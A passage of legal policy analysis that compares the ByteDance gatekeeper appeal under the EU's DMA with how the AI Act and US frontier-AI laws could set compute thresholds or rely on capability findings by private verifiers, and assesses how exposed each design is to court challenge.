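ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that the judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and should rule within months. No judgment appears to have followed by early December. Biondi's opinion would still help some companies, because he thinks the Commission must open an investigation once a company's arguments are strong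 enough.

Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, objects that ordinary competition law puts the burden of proof on the authority and lets companies bring new evidence to court, while gatekeepers get neither protection. This is a fair description, but the difference follows from what the legislature wrote. Companies can also meet the standard. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* notes that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser outright and designated none of the services it went on to investigate, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing.

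The AI Act also requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments for an exception, so the Commission will probably ask courts to apply the same standard. That standard would be harder for AI developers to meet, because ByteDance could draw on three years of data about an existing service, while a developer that notifies before training has only forecasts. The General Court also refused to consider evidence that ByteDance had not first submitted to the Commission. If it does the same in AI cases, a developer whose finished model is mediocre may be unable to use that result to overturn the classification. Biondi's point would not help, because the AI Act has no investigation stage either.

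### Three designs compared

| Design | Main objection in the US | Main objection in the EU | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute fixes a compute number | Unclear counting rules | Unclear counting rules, or an unfairly rejected rebuttal | Low |
| An agency may change the number | The agency exceeded its statute | The change affects an essential element | Moderate, and low if the power is express |
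| A private verifier finds a dangerous capability, which starts the duty | Private power, vagueness, and no hearing | The Meroni doctrine | High |

Developers would have little chance of overturning the fixed number, so they would argue about what counts towards it. SB 53's unclear treatment of fine-tuned models is an obvious subject for such a dispute.

A duty that depends on a private party's finding is the design most open to legal challenge because several objections apply to it at once. Suppose a federal law required a developer to tighten its security from the day a licensed verifier found that the developer's model "could significantly assist" in making a biological weapon. If a verifier made that finding about Firm D's model, Firm D could argue that a private company had made the decision, that the wording gave it no warning, that nobody had heard its side, and perhaps that the verifier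 also worked for a competitor.

Congress could remove most of these objections by defining the test and having the verifier send its finding to the Commerce Department. Firm D would get a chance to reply, and the finding would take effect after 14 days unless the department rejected it. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow by about 8 percent in that time. The department would need staff who could understand the finding, since Firm D would have a stronger case if it could show that nobody at the department had looked at it.
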